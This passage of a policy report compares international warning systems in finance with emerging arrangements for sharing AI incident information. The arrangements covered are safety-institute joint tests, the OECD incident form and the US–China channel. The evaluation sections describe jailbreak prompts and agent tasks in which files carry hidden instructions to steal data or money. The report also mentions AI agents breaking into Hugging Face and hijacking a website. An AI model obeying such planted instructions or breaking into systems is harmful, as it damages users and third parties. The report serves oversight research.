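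Suspension produced the reform in under 15 months, after four years of expressed concern had failed to. At the Sydney meeting the group also suspended El Salvador, again over its unit's independence, and lifted that suspension in 2019, according to the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs' Statement* (2019). Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the threat of suspension works on governments that want the information.

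In 2011 the group also threatened to suspend Switzerland's unit for sharing too little, because Swiss secrecy law kept the unit from giving account details to its counterparts abroad. Switzerland changed the law two years later. The group is not known to have suspended a unit for failing to volunteer a warning, and it is hard to see how it could, since members have no way to count the suspicions a unit keeps to itself, as they can with unanswered requests.

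When a country is suspended, the other members also lose their usual channel to it. In October 2023 the Egmont Group (2023) suspended Russia's unit, saying that the unit's position on the Russian government's actions had severely eroded trust. The members gave up a source in a country that matters a great deal to money-laundering investigators. An AI network that suspended members over a war or a trade dispute could lose contact with the country whose warnings it most needed.

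### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes the standards that financial intelligence units and banks follow. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, and it cannot fine anyone. But FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the wider network that works with these standards.

The pressure starts with a mutual evaluation. Experts from other countries read the laws of the country under review, visit it and question its officials and banks. They rate the country on whether it has the required rules and, separately, on whether the rules work. If the results are poor enough, the FATF may put the country on its list for "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a listed country has committed to fixing its weaknesses by agreed dates.

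A separate list names countries that the FATF considers high-risk. In October 2026 the FATF still called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks on business with Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The same notice includes the US Treasury's advice that American banks should consider the FATF's position when they review their own policies. The FATF's standard is not binding, but it can still hurt listed countries, because a bank that reads the list may ask for more paperwork, delay payments or drop customers from those countries altogether.

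In a study for the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joins the grey list. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and although the study tried to allow for this, the true effect may be smaller. Governments act as though listing matters. The FATF listed Nigeria in February 2023 (Dawn, *FATF suspends Russia’s membership over Ukraine war*) and removed it in October 2025 after it had completed its action plan (FATF, 2025). When the FATF removed four more countries a year later, it warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

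The grey list also supports the Egmont Group. A poor FATF rating for a country's financial intelligence unit can trigger an Egmont review, and the two bodies' rules overlap. For example, the Caribbean FATF's *Recommendation 40*, which reproduces the FATF standard on cooperation, lets an authority refuse a request from another authority that cannot protect the information, as Egmont's rules do.

Evaluators could similarly check whether a country has a point of contact for sending and receiving AI warnings, whether companies must report to that office, and whether anyone answers its phone at night. They could not easily find out whether the country had hidden an incident. Critics also object that the grey list consists mostly of poorer countries and seldom includes the rich countries that wrote the standards. A list for AI would be open to the same complaint, because the governments with the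 least money for AI oversight would get the worst ratings even though the most dangerous systems would be in other countries.

### What supervisors told each other about Lehman Brothers

Bank supervisors have a harder task than financial intelligence units, because they have to share bad news about their own banks. A bank's home supervisor is the one in the country where it has its headquarters, and its host supervisors are those in the other countries where it operates. Before 2008, home and host supervisors relied mainly on non-binding bilateral memoranda. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the home supervisor of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, signed one in 2006 with Britain's Financial Services Authority, which supervised Lehman's main European company.

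Lehman collected its subsidiaries' spare cash in New York each evening and sent back what they needed. On Friday 12 September 2008, about $8 billion left London and did not return. American officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. The directors of the London subsidiary learned only on Sunday night that the parent would file for bankruptcy and that no money was coming. They put the subsidiary into administration early on Monday.

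British officials knew that Lehman was in trouble because the last potential buyer was a British bank, Barclays. But nobody had given them a plan for the London company, and the memorandum did not oblige the SEC to have one. The two sides also disagree about whether the British had warned the Americans of an obstacle to the sale. Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. American officials said this surprised them on Sunday, while the British said they had made their concerns clear earlier.

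The SEC could not have passed on some of the most important facts, because it did not know them. In 2010 Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, found that Lehman had used an accounting device to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet shortly before publishing its results. It ran these transactions through London, where it had found lawyers willing to approve them. American regulators told Valukas they had not known about the device.

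### The Icelandic banks

In 2006 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki began offering British savers an online account called Icesave, and in May 2008 it began offering Icesave in the Netherlands. European rules let it do this through branches, which remained mainly the responsibility of Iceland's supervisor. That supervisor, a small agency in Reykjavik, was therefore overseeing a bank that held the savings of several hundred thousand people abroad.

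The British regulator became worried in early 2008 and pressed Landsbanki to move the accounts into a British subsidiary with its own capital. They were still negotiating when the bank failed. In August, Iceland's supervisor published stress tests that all the large Icelandic banks had passed. Dutch central bank officials later told a parliamentary inquiry that the Icelanders had misled them about Landsbanki's condition. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, made a similar complaint when he phoned his Icelandic counterpart on 7 October, the day Landsbanki collapsed. According to a transcript that Icelandic media published, he said Icelandic officials had kept telling him there was nothing to worry about.

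How much of this was concealment is unclear. A commission of Iceland's parliament concluded in 2010 that the head of the supervisor, several ministers and the central bank's governors had been negligent, so some of the reassurance may have been sincere. But a home supervisor who knows a bank is in trouble has a strong reason not to tell the hosts. They may seize the bank's local assets to protect their own savers, and the bank may then fail sooner. Britain did freeze Landsbanki's assets the day after the call, using a law that also covered terrorism. A health ministry that expects travel bans if it reports an outbreak has much the same reason to stay silent.

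### What supervisors changed after 2008

In November 2008 the G20 called for a supervisory college for every major international bank. A college is a standing group in which the bank's home supervisor and supervisors from the main host countries exchange assessments of the bank. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree on common standards, published non-binding principles for colleges in 2010. The EU made colleges compulsory and let supervisors from countries that host important branches take part. The largest banks also have crisis management groups, which plan in advance how to close or rescue the bank.

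These groups had a serious test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse nearly failed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, reviewed the episode later that year. It found that Swiss authorities had cooperated well with their American and British counterparts, but that communication with authorities in other countries where the bank operated needed to improve.

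Some host countries have also made themselves less dependent on warnings. Britain now expects most foreign banks to use a subsidiary if they want to take large amounts of ordinary savings. Silicon Valley Bank's British arm became a subsidiary in August 2022, so when its American parent failed seven months later, the Bank of England could sell it to HSBC over a weekend for £1. A government worried about foreign AI systems could require companies to keep logs, and the means to shut a system down, within its own jurisdiction. That would be expensive for companies, but it would help even if the foreign government gave no warning.

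### The Early Warning Exercise

Supervisory colleges deal with one bank at a time. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is supposed to notice dangers to whole economies, but it largely failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office examined the IMF's advice from 2004 to 2007 and found few clear warnings. Iceland's banks had grown from about the size of the country's economy to almost ten times its size, but in 2007 IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable".

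The evaluators blamed groupthink above all. Most IMF economists believed that a major financial crisis in a large rich country was unlikely, and those who doubted it had little to gain by speaking up. The IMF's departments worked separately. Some staff deferred to officials in the big economies, who seemed better informed, or feared that they would get no support if they challenged those officials. The IMF also had too little access to information. Its detailed reviews of national financial systems were voluntary, and the United States did not undergo one before the crisis. In 2010 the IMF made these reviews compulsory for 25 financial centres.

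The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs the Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 asked for it in November 2008, and after a trial in spring 2009 it became a regular part of the IMF's two main meetings each year. Staff from both bodies privately present unlikely but very damaging scenarios to finance ministers and central bank governors. The IMF concentrates on the economy and the FSB on financial regulation. They describe weaknesses, what could set off a crisis and how it would spread, but do not try to predict when one will happen.

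Secrecy lets staff name a vulnerable country without causing the panic they are warning about. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the exercise works, because they cannot compare the warnings with later events or see which ministers ignored them. And it does little to prevent groupthink, since people who share a mistaken assumption in public will probably share it in private too. A similar exercise for AI risks should therefore include some people whose job is to disagree.

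### Do countries that publish more data borrow more cheaply?

The IMF has also tried to make routine disclosure worthwhile for countries. Mexico published its foreign reserves only three times a year before its 1994 currency crisis, so investors discovered late that it was running out of dollars. In 1996 the IMF introduced the Special Data Dissemination Standard. Countries join voluntarily, but those that do must publish specified statistics, such as reserves, debts and government finances, on dates they announce in advance.

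John Cady, an IMF economist, estimated in 2005 that emerging economies paid about 0.75 percentage points less interest on new foreign-currency bonds after joining the standard. In 2017 Choi and Hashimoto, also writing for the IMF, studied this standard and a less demanding one. They found that a country's spread, the extra interest it pays above a safe benchmark, fell by about 15% in the year after it joined either. For a country with a spread of three percentage points, that would save $4.5 million a year on a billion-dollar bond.

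Countries often join while they are making other reforms that investors like, so these estimates may overstate the standard's effect. Choi and Hashimoto tested for this and still found the effect. But the political scientist Layna Mosley reported in 2003 that few of the investors she asked paid attention to the standard. Both findings could be right, because investors can use better data without knowing why a government publishes them.

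Joining a data publication standard does not guarantee that a government's figures are true. Greece had been a member of one for seven years when its new government announced in October 2009 that the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, more than three times the previous forecast. Under a similar standard for AI, governments could be asked to publish the number of incidents reported to them every quarter. Regular publication would make a single bad figure less embarrassing, but somebody would still have to check the numbers.

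### Warnings about Mythos in 2026

Finance ministers arrived at the IMF's spring meetings in Washington in April 2026 expecting to discuss the Middle East, but spent much of their time on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe flaws across all major operating systems and browsers. The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reports that only about 40 organisations had access to it in May. One was the bank JPMorgan Chase, which may therefore have known more about the danger than many bank supervisors did.

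Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, said in a speech on 15 April that Mythos was one reason regulators had become more worried about cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. He then asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported the plan on 18 May, but it is unclear whether the briefing went ahead as planned. The FSB's members include both China and the United States, as FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* notes, so a single meeting could have reached governments that rarely discuss such matters together.

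More general warnings followed in July, when the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published reports on the risks of AI models to financial institutions (PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, 2026). At the end of August, Bailey cautioned ministers about frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He called the cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system and urged firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once (reported in Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). According to Reuters, he also warned that G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (*AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog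 says*, 2026).

Financial authorities warned each other in 2026, quickly and at the highest level, that AI models could find dangerous flaws. The published accounts do not mention any authority telling a foreign counterpart about a particular flaw, partly because software makers and cybersecurity agencies usually handle such details and because sharing details of an unfixed flaw is dangerous. Legal reporting requirements also focus more on attacks than on flaws. Under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, banks must report major incidents, and authorities pass the reports on to other countries that may be affected. Reporting a serious threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary.

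Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests extending the FSB's crisis coordination arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI. This would not need a treaty, and the officials already know each other. But the FSB would still depend on companies for the facts. In April, even its well-connected chairman had to ask Anthropic what its model could do.

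## Tests, methods and incident forms shared by safety institutes and the OECD

Bank regulators had to ask Anthropic what Mythos could do, but some governments have safety institutes that can test such models themselves. Nine countries and the European Union have linked theirs in a network. Its members have published a good deal about how to test AI models but almost nothing about specific dangers they have found.

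### The network and its change of name

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The membership was unchanged in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

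The United States chaired the network at first. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, Britain became coordinator and the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the members' changing priorities and the pace of AI development.

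Politics probably mattered too. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Americans would have found it awkward to stay in a network that still had "safety" in its name.

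The members say their task is to build a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI and recognised ways to measure what it can do. They have not publicly promised to tell each other about incidents.

### Three institutes test the same model

In the first joint test, a trial run in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download from Meta, on the same public question sets. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the questions were probably too easy for the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to find out whether they would get the same results, and at first they did not.

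| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Experts from the three institutes met every week and compared their code and the model's answers. They traced the gap in maths scores to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software extracted the final result from them. After they fixed these settings, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

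The gap in reading comprehension arose instead because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones. None of the teams made a mistake, but a model does better when testers work harder to bring out its abilities, in hacking as well as reading. If one institute reports that a model can break into a power company's network and another reports that it can't, both may have tested it honestly. A government that receives a warning based on a test therefore needs to know how the sender ran the test.

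### Safeguards in ten languages

The Americans had also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found it much weaker in some, such as Yoruba and Swahili, than in English. But they had written the worked examples in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second joint test, which used native speakers. The institutes checked whether two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests equally well in ten languages. Singapore led the work and ran the tests. The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Each institute then judged the answers in one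 to three languages. Australia and Japan also ran some of the tests, in Mandarin and Japanese, to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in the best of the other languages, and the other model scored about 14 points lower.

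The institutes also tried using a third model as a judge, which would be much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of answers. Its verdicts differed from those of human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test would need and added cautions. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the cautions, but the human judge rejected it because it still helped the user.

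Human judges in different countries also sometimes disagree about what counts as failing a shared test. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the requests were no longer clearly improper.

The published report names both models but labels their scores only as "Model A" and "Model B". The institutes had found that one widely available model had clearly weaker safeguards than another, but they did not say which, so the report was not a useful warning to anyone else.

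### Testing agents together

The network published its third joint test in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. This time the institutes tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

Singapore led the first strand, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the user's request was vague enough to cause mistakes, for example because two people in the address book had the same name. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. France tried another model and a different way of instructing the AI judge,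 and South Korea tested models of different sizes.

The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. These figures are lower than in the second test, but not all the failures were dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. AI judges again proved unreliable. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

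Britain led the hacking strand. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with 40 and 79 tasks, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers changed one setting at a time and found that most made little difference. One model did worse when its output was made more random, but rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), barely helped. Running each task ten times was hardly more informative than running it five times.

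Results like these can save an institute a lot of computing time, but they go out of date. Agents in 2025 soon stopped making progress, whereas current ones can work productively for much longer, so a limit that was generous then may now be too low to show what a model can do.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third test, but the hacking strand used a version of one puzzle set that the American institute had prepared and published.

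### What the members exchange

The network's members mostly exchange methods, software, test questions and results. Several national institutes use Inspect, a free testing program from the British institute, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The members had just finished their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It is mainly for independent testers and covers choosing what to test, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping records.

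Safety institutes do not exchange everything they know. Canada's institute supports openness about the purpose and method of a test but would withhold the most sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons, because knowledge of evaluations can help an attacker. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting covers evaluation methods and does not mention live warnings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month.

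Members also cannot simply pass on their access to unreleased models. An institute gets this access through an agreement with a company, so a partner institute that wants to check a worrying result has to make its own arrangements. None of the three joint tests involved an unreleased model.

### Agreements between two governments

Governments cooperate more closely in pairs. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in which their institutes agreed to develop tests together, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff. Later that year the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

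In September 2026, however, the White House asked both companies not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1.

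Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. It regained access after 17 days, when the Trump administration reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also reports that a new White House task force had just said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If companies comply, the US government will have more incident information to share with its allies.

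The United States had a serious reason for the delay. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs American power stations, the government will want to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. But British power stations may run the same software, and a government that puts its own repairs first will also be tempted to warn its allies late. During those 17 days, Britain had less chance of discovering the danger for itself.

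On 13 October, two days after news of the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information about frontier models' capabilities and emerging risks. They will also share lessons on making their societies more resilient, and may exchange staff and coordinate tests. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

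This announcement comes closer to an arrangement for risk warnings than anything the wider network has published, because it names a secure route for them. But it sets no trigger or deadline, so each government still decides what is worth reporting. Much of Britain's information also comes from American companies, which may not have agreed to let Britain share it with Canada.

### The OECD's definitions and incident form

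The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has worked on the more basic problem that governments cannot easily compare AI incidents if they define "incident" differently.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. The paper also defines "serious" versions of both terms, and describes an AI disaster as a serious incident that may overwhelm a society's ability to cope.

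The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an incident because it harmed a company's property. The British test in which Mythos 5 attacked a software project without doing damage would be a hazard, as would most other near misses. But "hazard" is too broad a category to trigger warnings. Any model that people can jailbreak could plausibly lead to harm, and a government that reported every such model would overwhelm its partners with messages.

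The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025, adds a form with 29 criteria. Countries can adopt it and still decide under their own laws who must report and what happens after a report. The table shows a simplified selection of the fields, filled in for an invented incident.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Ordering agent cancels insulin supplies |
| What happened | A pharmacy chain's AI agent misread a supplier's notice and cancelled all orders for insulin. Eleven branches ran out. |
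| First known date | 2 November 2026 |
| Country | Denmark |
| Reported by | The national medicines regulator |
| Evidence | The agent's order log and the supplier's notice |
| AI system | The chain's ordering agent, version 3.1 |
| Developer and user | An American software company; a Danish pharmacy chain |
| Harm and severity | Physical harm, serious: two patients needed hospital treatment |
| People affected | Patients with diabetes |
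| Industry | Healthcare |
| Task and autonomy | Places and cancels orders without human approval |
| Model and training data | Not yet known |

Suppose Norwegian pharmacies use the same agent. For Norway, the event in Denmark is a hazard. To act on it, Norwegian officials need only three or four lines of the form, covering which agent and version is involved, what it did and what kind of notice confused it. The Danish regulator could not fill in the whole form quickly, because it needs information about the patients from the pharmacy and about the model from the developer. It would do better to send the urgent lines on the first day and the rest, such as the industry code and the training data, later, as under the nuclear convention.

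The complete form is more useful for learning. If twenty countries recorded incidents in the same way, an analyst could count how often agents that act without approval had harmed patients, and see whether one developer's products kept appearing. The form has to suit many kinds of harm. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD's introduction to it, begins with a woman whom a scammer deceived by posing as the actor Brad Pitt. Such scams are serious for the victims, but governments rarely need to send each other urgent warnings about them.

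### News reports and company questionnaires

The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to search news articles for events that fit the definitions and groups the articles by event. Governments do not have to fill in forms or admit anything, and officials in any country can read the results.

The OECD monitor's weakness is that it depends on journalists. It could not have shown that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website until Reuters revealed it about four months later. The number of entries can also rise because newspapers have become more interested in AI. Unlike the WHO, the OECD has no procedure for asking a government to verify news reports.

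A fourth tool collects information from companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. The OECD has run a reporting framework for it since February 2025. *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the framework's aims as transparency, accountability and easier comparison of the measures companies take against risks.

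The Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire for companies, not a form for reporting incidents as the title of that entry suggests. Companies describe how they identify risks, protect their models and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had answered by the spring of 2025. A government with no AI regulator can learn from these answers what good practice looks like, but not whether a company follows its own description when an agent escapes. Companies with the worst practices can also decline to answer.

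### The states and facts that shared tools leave out

Tools seem to be the easiest thing for governments to share. The United States rejected the amended health regulations and left the WHO, but it has stayed in the AI network. Once an institute publishes a program or a form, countries outside the network can use it too, with little extra work for anyone.

Shared methods can also make a warning more believable. If Britain told Japan that a new model could shut down hospital computers, and both countries' institutes used Inspect, Japanese testers could repeat the British test rather than take Britain's word for it. They would still need the model, which anyone can download if it is open. If it is unreleased, they could test it only if the company and perhaps the White House agreed.

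The main objection is that China, which develops some of the most capable models, is outside the network. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries with shared economic and security interests can cooperate most deeply, while wider groups have less common ground. That is a good reason for the ten members not to wait for China. They can also test the models that Chinese companies publish, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But these tests cannot reveal an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, and the members have no Chinese counterpart to call about one.

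Even among the network's members, cooperation on tools and methods has not led governments to tell each other much about what has gone wrong. This also matters for the Paris Declaration, which relies on the network.

The members' experts know each other, and some met weekly during the first test. The members could still build on these contacts by agreeing that an institute whose own test affects outside systems will tell the others within a day, even if it has to leave out the company's secrets. Under this rule, Britain would have had to send a notice in July 2026. The rule would cover very few events, but the institutes would not depend on a company to report them.

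## The US–China channel for AI incidents and earlier hotlines

The safety institutes' network has no Chinese member, but in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct government channel for AI incidents. They have published no rules for it, and neither is known to have used it. The United States and the Soviet Union ran similar hotlines during the Cold War, and the American and Chinese armed forces have had hotlines for years, so there is a good deal of evidence about when they work.

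### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed on the government website gov.cn. Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had already agreed on such talks in 2023, and officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

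On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that China did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

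On 25 September, the final day of Xi's visit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the agreement on the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese government published its own list of results on the 26th.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

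Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump argued that rules on AI might hold back innovation, whereas Xi wanted people to stay in charge of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

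The only new AI commitment reported from Shenzhen is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to this (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major operations, so the commitment's scope is unclear.

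By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was open. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate working session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The American and Chinese texts

The American text is a few sentences in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes the White House document in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is the seventh of eight points in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

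| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of a new name |

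The texts are almost identical apart from their name for the technology. Trump wants all American documents to say "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the American term probably does not refer to a narrower class of systems. A careful drafter would still have made this explicit, since an official who did not want to report a chatbot's mistake could argue that the chatbot was not superintelligent.

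Both governments have committed themselves publicly to a bilateral channel for incidents, alongside regular talks. In legal terms this is a political pledge. The texts leave most of the practical questions open:

- Trigger: neither text defines an incident. The American proposal concerned threats to national security, Bessent later spoke of serious incidents, and EconoTimes adds that these would involve each country's own models.
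- Operator: neither text names an office. The Treasury and Chinese trade officials negotiated the channel, but that does not mean they will run it.
- Response time: there is no deadline for sending a warning or confirming that one has arrived.
- Duty to answer: a government that receives a message may ignore it.
- Follow-up questions: nothing corresponds to the nuclear convention's rule that a state must answer requests for more information promptly where it reasonably can.

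In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also finds it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

A recent case shows how important the trigger is. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the error. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, two days before Bessent made his proposal, and *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) retells CNN's account in a Chinese state newspaper.

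A definition based on the danger of conflict would cover this near miss, but one based on loss of control would not, because no model escaped or attacked anything. Even if the near miss were covered, the United States would hardly have volunteered that its special forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, let alone how its analyst had obtained the ship's manifest. The channel would have been more useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because Washington could then have quickly explained that it was acting on an error.

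Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people use in cyberattacks. If such misuse counts as an incident, American officials could send a complaint every week, and Chinese officials might stop treating messages on the channel as urgent. The two governments would do better to reserve the channel for events that could spread quickly or look like a deliberate attack by the other state.

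### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The line between Moscow and Washington did not actually use telephones.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the new Soviet ambassador there, later recalled that his embassy handed its coded cables to a telegraph messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev sent his last offer over Moscow's public radio, which was faster.

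The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. They chose teleprinters because written messages gave translators more time and left less room for misunderstanding than phone calls. Each side wrote in its own language. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a reserve. The reserve was useful when a Finnish farmer ploughed up the cable. Operators on both sides worked around the clock and sent each other test messages every hour. The Americans used passages from writers such as Shakespeare for these tests.

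The memorandum specified the equipment in detail and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. But it did not specify when a leader should write or require the other to reply. These omissions did little harm, because both leaders wanted the link and knew that a message sent on it would reach the other.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft to the scene and told Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. A government whose AI agent had escaped might need to send the same kind of message, to explain an alarming event before the other side misinterpreted it.

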